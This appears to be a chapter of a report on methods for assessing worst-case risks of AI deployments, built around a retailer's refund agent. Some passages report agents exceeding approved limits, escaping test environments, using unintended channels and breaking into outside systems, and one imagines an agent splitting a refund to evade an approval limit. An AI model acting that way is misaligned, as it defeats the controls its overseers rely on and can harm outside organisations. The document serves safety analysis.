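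Most thresholds for AI are also vague. Jackson and colleagues found that they are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do. Two assessors could disagree, for example, about whether a model provides "meaningful uplift" towards making a biological weapon. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is more concrete. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This specifies how severe the event must be, but someone must still judge what is plausible.

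### What a payment cap changes

The £3 million loss comes from the bank holiday fraud, in which nobody stops the false payments for three days. To estimate its yearly chance, the team can break the story into steps, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends, and give each a range:

- the chance that someone finds a wording that gets any claim approved: 20% to 80%
- the chance that they share it, if they find it: 10% to 50%
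- the chance that nobody stops the payments for three days, if they share it: 10% to 50%.

None of these ranges looks unreasonable, but multiplying the low figures gives 0.2% and multiplying the high ones gives 20%, so the expected loss is between £6,000 and £600,000 a year. The saving of £300,000 falls inside that range, and the team has no record of past frauds that it could use to narrow it.

The retailer could instead limit the loss by having the payment system pay no more than £40,000 a day in refunds that it cannot match to a returned item checked by warehouse staff. Suppose these unmatched refunds normally come to £25,000 a day. A £40,000 cap on all refunds would be too tight, because ordinary requests could come to £150,000 a day if the agent approved every one.

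| | No cap | £40,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss over three days | £3 million | £120,000 |
| Expected yearly loss at a 0.2% chance | £6,000 | £240 |
| Expected yearly loss at a 20% chance | £600,000 | £24,000 |

The team still knows no more about the probability, and its highest estimate is still 100 times its lowest. But even the highest estimate now gives an expected loss of only 8% of the saving, so the uncertainty no longer affects the decision. A retailer with a rule that no single fast fraud may cost more than £250,000 could also approve the capped agent without estimating any probability. Only a manager who judged solely by the worst loss would still prefer the clerks, whose worst fraud costs £40,000.

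All of this depends on the cap holding. It has to be in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it, and engineers can test it by asking a copy of the system to pay £40,001. Once false claims have used up the day's £40,000, though, customers with genuine claims have to wait. Ordinary unmatched refunds come to £25,000 a day, which is about 830 customers at an average of £30 each. The software should therefore pass claims to a clerk when the cap is reached, instead of refusing them.

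The cap adequately limits financial losses only when the fraud is fast. The patient fraudsters' £10,000 a day would bring the daily total to only £35,000, which is too low to trigger the cap. The cap also doesn't prevent the disclosure of addresses, because a disclosure involves no payment.

### Prevention, recovery and residual risk

A prevention control stops a bad event from happening or makes it less likely, while a recovery control limits the harm once the event has begun. Removing addresses from the records the agent can read is prevention. The payment cap is mostly recovery, because fraudsters can still find and use the wording but get less money before someone intervenes.

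Recovery controls suit losses that the retailer can repair or absorb. It can repay a customer, hire clerks for a week to clear a queue, or absorb a £120,000 fraud. It can do much less for a customer whose former partner has obtained their new address. Staff could warn the customer in time only if they noticed the disclosure within hours, which is unlikely because the review happens the next day. The retailer should therefore put most of its effort into preventing disclosures, even if frauds are far more common.

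Carpenter and colleagues define mitigation as an action at a turning point in a disaster story that reduces the expected loss, which includes both kinds of control. In one of their stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. If monitoring detected the terrorist's request, security agencies could check laboratories for the ingredients, which might prevent the attack, and warn passengers, which might reduce casualties.

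Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. Even with addresses removed, the agent might tell the former partner which collection shop a parcel went to. The team should record each remaining risk and the name of the manager who accepted it. Managers can reasonably accept a fraud loss on the company's behalf, but they have less right to accept a danger to customers who don't know about it, so the limit on that kind of risk should be stricter.

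Some safety engineers aim for a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they stop when the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. With the cap in place, the expected loss from the fast fraud is at most £24,000 a year. A night team costing £100,000 a year would be disproportionate if preventing this loss were its only purpose. Hiding the location of the collection shop might take an engineer two days and is clearly worth doing.

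An approval should also come with conditions for reopening it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends setting triggers in advance, such as a major model update, a newly discovered exploit or a scheduled review, and naming the person who must start the new assessment. It distinguishes key risk indicators, which show that a danger is growing, from key control indicators, which show whether a safeguard still works.

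The retailer could use the daily total of unmatched refunds as a risk indicator, and repeat the analysis if its weekly average exceeds £32,000. The patient fraudsters would trigger this at £35,000 a day, after taking about £70,000. The retailer could also try each month to exceed the cap on a test copy of the system. This would serve as a control indicator as long as the copy has the same settings as the live system.

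### Probabilistic risk assessment with bands

In its version of probabilistic risk assessment, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* replaces exact probabilities with broad bands, because exact figures for events that have never happened would look more precise than they are. It has six severity levels, defined by deaths, money and several other kinds of harm:

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage |
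|---|---|---|
| 1: Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
| 2: Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more |
| 3: Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more |
| 4: Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more |
| 5: Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more |
| 6: Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more |

The framework is for risks to society, so the refund agent's £3 million fraud is too small for the money scale, but one death is enough for level 1. The money and death scales can give different levels for the same event. One death is equivalent to $10 million of damage at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, but to $1 million at level 4, so an event that does $50 billion of damage and kills 5,000 people is level 4 by money and level 3 by deaths.

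The top likelihood band covers anything more likely than 1 in 10, and most bands span a factor of ten. The estimate of 0.2% to 20% for the bank holiday fraud falls across three of them. Assessors look up an event's likelihood and severity bands in a table to get a risk level from 0 to 9. An event with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing 500 million people gets a 6, as does an event with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 700. The expected deaths are five and seven, so for these two events the table gives much the same ranking as expected loss.

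The published table has no band for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. A globally catastrophic event scores 6 if its chance is just above this gap and 0 if it is just below. An assessor who believes the chance is 1 in a billion therefore has to choose between treating the event as serious and ignoring it.

When assessors disagree, they compare the reasoning behind their separate estimates, and the framework uses the highest estimate that remains. It also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that averaging does not hide a serious one. This sensibly guards against underestimating a danger, but the highest of ten estimates will usually be higher than the highest of three, even for the same system. Comparing two AI systems this way is fair only if similar numbers of people examined each for a similar time.

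The steps in a scenario can also affect one another. A three-day delay is more likely if fraudsters choose a bank holiday weekend than an ordinary Tuesday, so analysts have to estimate the chance of a delay for the day an attacker would pick. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related, and that most current AI risk models are built on the assumption that none are.

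*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* acknowledges that people find it hard to distinguish one very small probability from another, and that a second team may not reproduce the first team's numbers. The spreadsheet that implements the framework was an early version in initial user testing when the paper came out. The spreadsheet's most useful feature for a retailer may be its log, where assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. For example, if a test showed that attackers got past a filter 30% of the time, an assessor would enter that as partial evidence for one step, along with the test conditions.

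### Asking underwriters to price the stories

Insurers have long experience of putting figures on rare events. Once scenario writers have produced a disaster story, Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate how often the event would happen and how much it would cost. In the simple insurance model, which adds up a random number of losses of random size, the average is:

expected yearly loss = average number of events a year × average loss per event

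Suppose the refund fraud happens once every five years on average. Four times out of five, staff stop it after a day and it costs £1 million. Otherwise it runs for three days and costs £3 million. The average loss per fraud is £1.4 million, so the expected loss is £280,000 a year. If every fraud were assumed to be the worst one, the expected loss would be £600,000 a year. An underwriter therefore needs the milder versions of a story as well as the extreme one. The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are, since about 82% of years would have no fraud of this kind.

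The simple model assumes that one event does not make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks often cluster after someone discovers an exploit. If the retailer switched the agent back on before fixing the fault, everyone who had read the fraud forum could try again.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters separate because someone who has just described a vivid catastrophe may struggle to judge its probability calmly. In their model, the separation helps if the underwriters become more accurate as the imagined disaster gets larger. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, an analyst who took no part in the exercise could avoid a false alarm that the participants raise. The model cannot show which description fits real underwriters, and Carpenter and colleagues report no trial. A retailer could still apply the idea cheaply by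 having security staff write the stories and finance staff judge how likely they are.

The US government's terrorism exercise shows that insurers can do part of this work. As Carpenter explains, the Treasury publishes a scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In August 2026, Carpenter proposed a similar exercise for AI.

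Carpenter expects the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. But in the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate only how much an event would cost, not how likely it is. A similar exercise for AI could correct exaggerated estimates of severity, but it would not show which scenarios are implausible unless the government also asked about likelihood, as Carpenter and colleagues do in their earlier model.

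Critics may also doubt that the exercise could handle an AI disaster that spread around the world and set off others. Carpenter replies that the damage would still consist of things insurers already price, whether or not AI caused it, and that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable. This reply is convincing for a single cyberattack but less so for a chain of disasters, because insurers normally estimate the cost of one event assuming that most of the economy keeps working.

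Insurers are undecided about covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies are next renewed, because the risks are too broad and obscure to price. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on matters such as incident data and standards.

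If an insurer will quote, the retailer gets a second opinion on the risk from someone with money at stake. A premium of £90,000 a year for £3 million of cover would suggest that the insurer puts the annual chance of a total loss below 3%, since the premium must also pay for the insurer's costs and profit.

### What a survey of experts can support

When nobody has data or a price, decision-makers often turn to expert opinion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their estimates. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For 18 of these risks, the average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against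 AI risks.

With practical, cost-effective measures, the averages for five risks still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The averages for all 24 risks remained above 5%.

"Catastrophic" covers a wide range of harms here: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (which a single hurricane can cause), or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts estimate a probability of 1% and one estimates 91%, the average is 10%, which none of them believes.

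The overall risk also depends on how the individual risks are related, so the estimates can't simply be added up. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying event, it would be 10%. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate against, and for most of these catastrophes there is none.

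MIT observes that most established risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. This is a good reason for governments to take the subject seriously, since even a tenth of the estimated risk would be alarming. The survey can also help people decide which risks to study first. It cannot help a retailer decide whether to deploy a refund agent, because none of the questions concerned a particular system with particular permissions.

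The experts also judged that the people most exposed to AI risks, such as users and the public, are not those most responsible for addressing them. Similarly, the retailer chooses the refund desk's safeguards, but the customer in hiding bears the worst consequences if they fail.

### Too much caution or too much confidence

Critics of worst-case rules make a strong argument that they penalize careful analysis. If the worst case alone decides, the teams that search hardest are the most likely to have their projects refused, because more searching can reveal worse outcomes but can rule out those already found only by proving them wrong. Anyone who wants to stop a project also needs only a frightening story. If an analyst assigns an infinite loss to one imagined event, no benefit can outweigh it. Carpenter and colleagues want more disaster scenarios, but they warn governments against imposing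 the tightest restrictions merely because an exercise ended in the destruction of the world.

Refusing to deploy a useful system also does harm, though the harm is less visible. For example, customers may wait a week for a clerk to issue a refund that the system could have issued in a minute.

Other researchers think unjustified reassurance is the greater danger. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* cites 2024 work by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that safety tests rest on assumptions that developers often fail to state, and that the tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. A retailer would therefore be wrong to conclude that its agent is safe because 300 attempts to obtain a forbidden refund failed.

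The paper makes similar criticisms of AI companies' safety frameworks. These frameworks treat building more capable models as the default instead of requiring a justification for each step, and they typically rely on the company's own evaluation. A formal argument that a system is safe can also seem stronger than it is because it covers only a narrow set of uses.

Neither side believes that anyone can supply reliable probabilities for the most serious outcomes. They disagree about who should have to produce evidence and what should happen when nobody can. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* argues that missing data calls for more precaution when the stakes are high. A critic can reply that this gives the most influence to the scenarios with the least evidence. Limiting the analysis to outcomes that the deployment could cause partly answers this objection, but many of those outcomes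 would still be very unlikely.

Once engineers have capped the refund agent's payments and removed the addresses, there is little left to dispute, because they can check both limits and both work however the model behaves. The dispute matters much more for a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses will use, because no single company can cap the harm it might do, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. In such cases, the developer should have to provide more evidence when the possible loss is larger or harder to reverse. A safe system must be able to produce that evidence, so regulators should not demand proof that nothing could go wrong, which no model could provide. They should also require developers to look for problems, since asking only that there be no known problems would reward developers for not looking.

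## Checking whether an analysis can be trusted

A worst-case analysis can fail in four ways. It may miss real hazards (poor coverage). Another competent team might have found different hazards (poor reliability). Its scores may be wrong, so that a failure rated as yearly happens every week (poor calibration). Or it may be excellent but lead to no changes in the system (lack of usefulness).

Doing well on one of these is weak evidence of doing well on the others. Two teams of engineers could agree on every hazard because both overlooked the customer in hiding. A third team could find every hazard and give the list to a manager who never reads it. The retailer therefore needs several checks. Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is the most tempting check, but it is among the weakest.

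### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose the refund agent has run for 30 days, and staff have reviewed 3,000 cases without finding a disclosed address. If the true rate of disclosures is p, the chance of finding none in 3,000 randomly chosen cases is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000, so at 95% confidence the clean record rules out only higher rates. At 5,000 requests a day, that still allows five disclosures a day. Dividing 3 by the number of cases reviewed gives roughly the same limit. To rule out more than one disclosure every 20 days, staff would have to review 300,000 cases without finding any, which would take over eight years.

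Even this calculation is optimistic, because it holds only if reviewers recognise every disclosure they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to ten a day. The calculation also depends on next month's customers behaving like last month's. They may not, since a fraud ring that has not yet discovered the agent would not appear in the record.

Some failures have happened that nobody has detected yet. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 published incidents in which AI agents went beyond their approved limits or tried to. In one of them, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, so for nearly eight weeks even OpenAI would not have counted the incident.

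A clean record also doesn't show why nothing went wrong. Bouke treats the chance of a harmful action as a product:

chance of harm = chance that the agent attempts it × chance that its surroundings let it succeed

In one evaluation that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Counting only the successes gives a failure rate of 12%, although the agent tried in 92% of the runs. Of the 102 agent evaluations in the audit, only 11 scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones. The retailer can avoid this mistake by logging every payment that its payment system refuses. If the log shows 40 refused second refunds in a month, the retailer has lost no money, but it depends on a single check and should keep that check on.

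A system can be in a dangerous state for weeks before anyone is harmed. The USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage at the company. Google has software that reduces a service's computing quota if the service isn't using all of it. The software received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a cut. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't warn anyone. The scheduled cut caused no outage until it took effect.

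### Estimating what two teams missed

A better check is to have two teams analyse the deployment without contact and compare their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for hazards. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists:

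estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

The larger list, with 30 hazards, contains 18 of the other team's 24, or 75%. If the team that wrote it is equally good at finding all other hazards, its 30 are 75% of the total, which must be 40. Together the teams have found 36 different hazards, so about four are still missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true number missing anywhere from zero to about nine. This estimate doesn't show what the missing hazards are, and they could include the worst.

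The estimate is usually too low, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose the refund agent has 20 obvious hazards, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, which each team has a 20% chance of finding. Each team will list about 26 hazards, and about 18 will be on both lists, so together they will have found about 34. The formula then gives a total of 38, when the real total is 60. The teams would believe they had missed about four hazards when they had missed about 26.

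Shared blind spots are the extreme case. If nobody on either team has worked with victims of domestic violence, both teams may miss every hazard of that kind, and none of the three numbers will reflect those hazards. The teams should therefore have different backgrounds and work separately. Running the same language model twice is a poor substitute for using two teams, for the same reasons that a model is a poor reviewer of its own list.

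Using teams that differ by design can instead make the estimate too high. In the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, the STPA analyst found 22 hazards in a car's collision-avoidance system and the FMEA analyst found 19. Counting each broad hazard only once, 11 were found by both. The formula gives a total of 38 hazards, eight more than the two analysts found between them. But if each method tends to find hazards that the other does not cover, this reduces the overlap and makes 38 too high.

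Someone also has to decide which entries match. If a strict judge accepts only 15 matches between the retailer's two lists instead of 18, the estimated total rises from 40 to 48, and the estimated number missing from both lists rises from four to nine. The judge should settle the matching rule before seeing the lists. It is sensible to treat the result as a warning, because a small overlap means that the search is unfinished, but a large one is only mildly reassuring.

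### How far analysts agree

Hospitals have tested agreement between FMEA teams more directly than AI companies have. In 2009, two teams from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams identified the same main steps, but according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, they did not reach similar conclusions about what could go wrong and how severe it would be.

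Some disagreement reflects real differences. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* covers a radiotherapy technique at two centres. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time ranked first among the failures at one centre and 15th at the other, mainly because the second centre rated it as much easier to detect, with a score lower by almost a factor of three. That centre double-checks its manual calculation and measures the dose each patient receives, so it would probably catch the error more often. But the raters were supposed to ignore such safeguards, and the study suggests that some counted them anyway. Two teams at the retailer could disagree for the same reason if one assumed that the next-day review would catch a failure and the other ignored the review.

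Many teams don't keep a record of how their scorers disagreed. For *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently, but the team then discussed the differences until it agreed, and kept no formal record of the differences. Consensus may well improve the scores, but if only the agreed score is kept, a row where both physicists gave a 5 looks the same as one where they gave a 2 and an 8 and settled on a 5. Keeping the original scores takes no extra work, and a wide gap between them is a good sign that the team needs more evidence.

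STPA has the same problem, and it has been measured less. Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and different hazards, but they did not measure the variation. They regard it as normal for qualitative safety methods, which are meant to expose judgements to scrutiny rather than eliminate them. That is a fair defence if someone does scrutinise the judgements, but a retailer that pays for one analysis sees one set of hazards and cannot know how different another set would have been. Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to propose loss scenarios, and say this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

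*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing judgement with facts that anyone can look up. It breaks likelihood and impact down into 64 observable factors. To rate how likely an AI system is to treat people unfairly, an assessor checks whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether the application is new, and how many such incidents there have been. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor. A system with many users and data that is both sensitive and valuable would get at least 4 out of 5 for the impact of a leak.

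Two assessors who count the same factors should reach similar scores, so the proposal could well improve reliability. It may do less for accuracy. An assessor at the retailer still has to recognise that a delivery address is sensitive, which is the step at which an engineer is most likely to go wrong. The suggested formula also has a flaw:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

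Control effectiveness is rated from 1 to 5, so a team that rates its safeguards 5 reduces any risk score to zero, however severe the risk. This is dangerous because many safeguards for advanced AI have little or no record of use in real conditions, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Murphy and Matthews say their framework still needs testing in organisations, including to see whether it reduces incidents.

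### Planted hazards and outside experts

If two teams miss the same hazard, comparing their findings won't reveal it, but planting hazards will reveal any planted ones they miss. Someone outside the teams copies the deployment and adds ten faults. They might, for example, let the agent change customer records as well as read them, remove the check for second refunds, or send the fraud alarm to a former employee's address. If a team finds eight, its estimated coverage of similar faults is 80%, but with only ten faults the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

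The score covers only faults that somebody thought of planting. These tend to be wrong settings, which are easy to insert and which a careful reader of the configuration will find. No one can plant the hazard that a violent former partner poses, because it arises from the customers' lives and is already present. An analysis can therefore score high and still miss the most serious hazard, though a low score is strong evidence that the analysis can't be trusted.

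Planting is also a good way to test the people who check an AI system's work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines a research agent whose monitoring system includes regular synthetic attacks, which test whether the human auditor and the automated monitors still catch them. The retailer could mix 20 fictional false claims into the cases its staff review each month. In the calculation about 3,000 clean cases, the share they catch would replace the assumption that reviewers notice everything.

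Outside experts can spot hazards that neither a team nor a planter thought of. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, showed the antibiotic analyses to other professionals at the same hospitals. One consultant noticed that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age, and thought some failures deserved a much higher priority. Another had no criticisms of the findings but questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales, and a third was satisfied.

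Those were the only three replies from 56 people, after three weeks of reminders. An expert review that draws few comments may mean that the analysis is good, or that busy people did not read it. A reviewer who adds two hazards shows that the analysis was incomplete, but not how incomplete. The retailer would learn more by asking a former refund clerk to write a list before seeing the team's. The overlap between the two lists could then be used to estimate the total number of hazards, as in a small capture-recapture study.

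### Checking against past incidents

Shebl and colleagues also compared the two teams' findings with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. After exclusions, 22 reports concerned the process the teams had analysed. Thirteen of these (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were about doses that patients never received and two were about a drug prescribed by the wrong route.

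The teams had therefore missed only two types of failure, but those two accounted for nine of the 22 incidents, and one of them, missed doses, was the most common type. A list can contain nearly every type of failure and still leave out a large share of incidents. The teams may have overlooked missed doses because nothing happens when a nurse doesn't give a drug. A team analysing the refund agent could similarly overlook claims that the agent never answers.

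The scores did not match the reports either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams rated the severity of most failures between 5 and 7 out of 10, but every matching report recorded minor harm or none.

These gaps are weaker evidence of bad calibration than they look. Hospital staff do not report everything, so the true rates were probably higher than the database suggests. The severity comparison has a different problem. The reports record what happened to particular patients, but Shebl and colleagues think the teams may have been imagining the worst effect. Severity should mean the worst effect in a worst-case analysis, so 13 mild incidents cannot show that the teams rated it too high. A fair test compares a prediction with a count of the same thing. If the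 retailer's team predicts that the agent will wrongly pay 1% of requests, reviewers should find about 30 wrong payments in 3,000 cases, and finding 60 would mean that the actual rate was twice the prediction. This would test the team's judgement of common failures, but not its estimate for the bank holiday fraud.

Google's five-month pilot of STPA is the best-known check of the method against software incidents. It took only two part-time engineers, and Google thinks STPA could have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is more persuasive than an invented example because those incidents were real.

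Its weakness is hindsight, because after an outage everyone knows which part of the system deserves attention. Falzone and Sloss write that when they analysed the quota software, one scenario "quickly jumped out", in which a complicated calculation of current usage gave too low a figure. An analyst working before 2021 would have met that scenario among many others, with nothing to mark it as important. The published claim also leaves out the total number of incidents, so the result could be an impressive four out of five or an unimpressive four out of 50.

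Google could repeat the test more strictly by giving the old design documents to analysts who have never heard of the outages and counting how many of the outages they anticipate. The torpedo experiment with premortems came closer to this stricter test, because its teams did not know which problems the real project had run into.

### Would anyone have listed the agent incidents of 2026?

There are now enough incidents involving AI agents to test an analysis against. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Bouke's 22 incidents come from several developers and testing organisations, and the search for them ended in September, so the two counts measure different things.

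In most of Bouke's incidents, an agent working on a task in a test or training environment continued past the limits of what it was allowed to do, and nothing stopped it. In 19 of the 22, an environment meant to be isolated had an open connection to the outside. In at least six, the agent could not complete its task within the rules, and in nine others it is unclear from the reports whether it could. Seven incidents involved several agents, which in every case communicated through a channel that the environment's designers had not intended.

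A few lists written in advance can be compared with these. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, published in September 2025, includes the hazard that an agent "creates unauthorized communication channels". All seven incidents with several agents happened later, between April and July 2026. A generous judge would count all seven as successful predictions, but a strict one would object that the hazard's example is a covert connection to an outside service, in an analysis about stolen code, and that agents passing messages to one another is a different route to a different loss.

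The same analysis covers harm to outsiders less well. In several incidents, agents got into other organisations' systems. The analysis lists only losses to the AI company, so such a break-in would count as a legal problem or damage to the company's reputation. None of the published hazards describes a break-in of this kind, but the analysis publishes only four of its 18 hazards, so outside readers cannot score the other 14.

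A careful list would probably have included the general outcome in most of these cases, because an agent escaping a test environment is an obvious risk, but it would have included the specific route much less often. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. Analysts using STPA consider what happens when a command has no effect, but they would have found this case only if they had listed "abandon the task" among the agent's own commands. Most would think of stopping as something people do to an agent. But these judgements are all made after the event, so they have the same weakness as Google's.

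The retailer can still learn from the pattern. Suppose a customer has a genuine claim for £350, and no manager is available to approve a payment above £200. A persistent agent might get around the limit by sending two payments of £175. The retailer's list of worst outcomes already includes large losses from repeated refunds, but its attack tree has no branch in which the agent evades a limit to finish an honest task. By this standard, the retailer's analysis gets credit only for identifying the outcome.

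Incidents are an unrepresentative sample. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. They also list identifying unprecedented events as an open problem in the field. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment, so the collection is better for testing an AI developer's analysis than a retailer's. An analyst who has already read about an incident also can't show that they would have predicted it, and the same is true of a language model whose training data includes the reports.

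### Whether the analysis changed anything

An analysis is useful only if someone finishes it and acts on it. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes the introduction of FMEA in a Finnish children's hospital department. Staff proposed 19 subjects in six months and completed analyses of eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others, and in three cases the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary. The eight teams needed only two to four hours each, so even with a quick method, more than half of the proposed analyses may never start.

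The teams identified 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. One action was to replace the glass bottles used for pasteurising breast milk, which the team expected to help with four of the five failures it had found. Planned actions are better evidence than a long list of hazards, but they may not be carried out or reduce failures. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues observe that FMEA studies usually recommend actions and seldom report fewer failures afterwards.

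Google has had a similar difficulty with training. Only about half the people who registered for its first three-day STPA workshop came. Those who attended workshops enjoyed them, but most did not go on to analyse their own systems. The results were better where experienced staff did the work. Falzone and Sloss report that analyses that each took only weeks of engineer time have found hundreds of scenarios, and that Google fixed them before they caused an outage. This is good evidence that STPA changes what engineers build, but it can't show how many outages Google avoided, because nobody knows which scenarios would otherwise have happened.

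The retailer can measure how useful the analysis is without waiting for an accident. Before the analysis starts, engineers list the safeguards they already plan to add. Afterwards, someone identifies the changes that were not on that list and tests whether each one works. If the £40,000 payment cap is new and holds when a tester tries to exceed it, the analysis has cut the worst three-day fraud from £3 million to £120,000. That reduction does not count as a result of the analysis if the engineers had already planned the cap.

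### Demonstrations and the missing study

Most studies that apply these methods to AI are demonstrations, in which the people who propose or adapt a method also apply it and judge the results. Examples include the studies of the calendar agent, the simulated drone, the attack trees for OpenClaw, and FMEA for machine learning. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* is one person's analysis of a scenario from someone else's paper. Carlucci and colleagues studied a fictional company and say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. A few studies use an outside standard, such as experts' FMEA worksheets, but that standard is another analysis rather than a record of actual failures.

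A demonstration can show that a method is workable and that its results make sense to informed readers, but it cannot measure coverage because the author decides which hazards count. Authors also have little reason to publish failed attempts. Carlucci and colleagues deserve credit for reporting two patterns they discarded, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

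A prospective study would help most, but none appears to exist. Researchers would recruit organisations about to deploy AI agents and randomly assign an analysis method to each deployment. Each team would deposit its list of worst cases with an independent body before launch. The lists would have to stay sealed at first because they describe how to attack working systems. A year or two later, judges who did not know which method produced each list would compare the lists with what had happened.

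A team could achieve perfect coverage by listing thousands of hazards, or by writing "the agent causes harm", so the scoring rules should limit the number of entries and require each to name a loss and how it would happen. Judges should score these two parts separately, because a team that foresees a loss but not how it would happen may defend against the wrong thing.

A harder problem is that a good analysis prevents the incidents it predicts. If the retailer reads its list, caps payments and suffers no large fraud, counting only losses would make the prediction look like a false alarm. Researchers could also count blocked attempts, and test each predicted route on a copy of the system from before the changes.

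If one deployment in 50 has a serious incident each year, a study of 100 deployments would record about two in a year, which is too few to compare methods. A study of 1,000 would record about 20 and could measure how well each method anticipates frauds, leaks and wrongful refusals. But a method that does well on those might still miss a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

The retailer can test its own list without waiting for researchers. It can save a dated copy on the day the refund agent goes live. Each time something goes wrong, or the payment system blocks an action that would have caused a loss, someone who did not write the list can check whether it includes that loss and the route to it.
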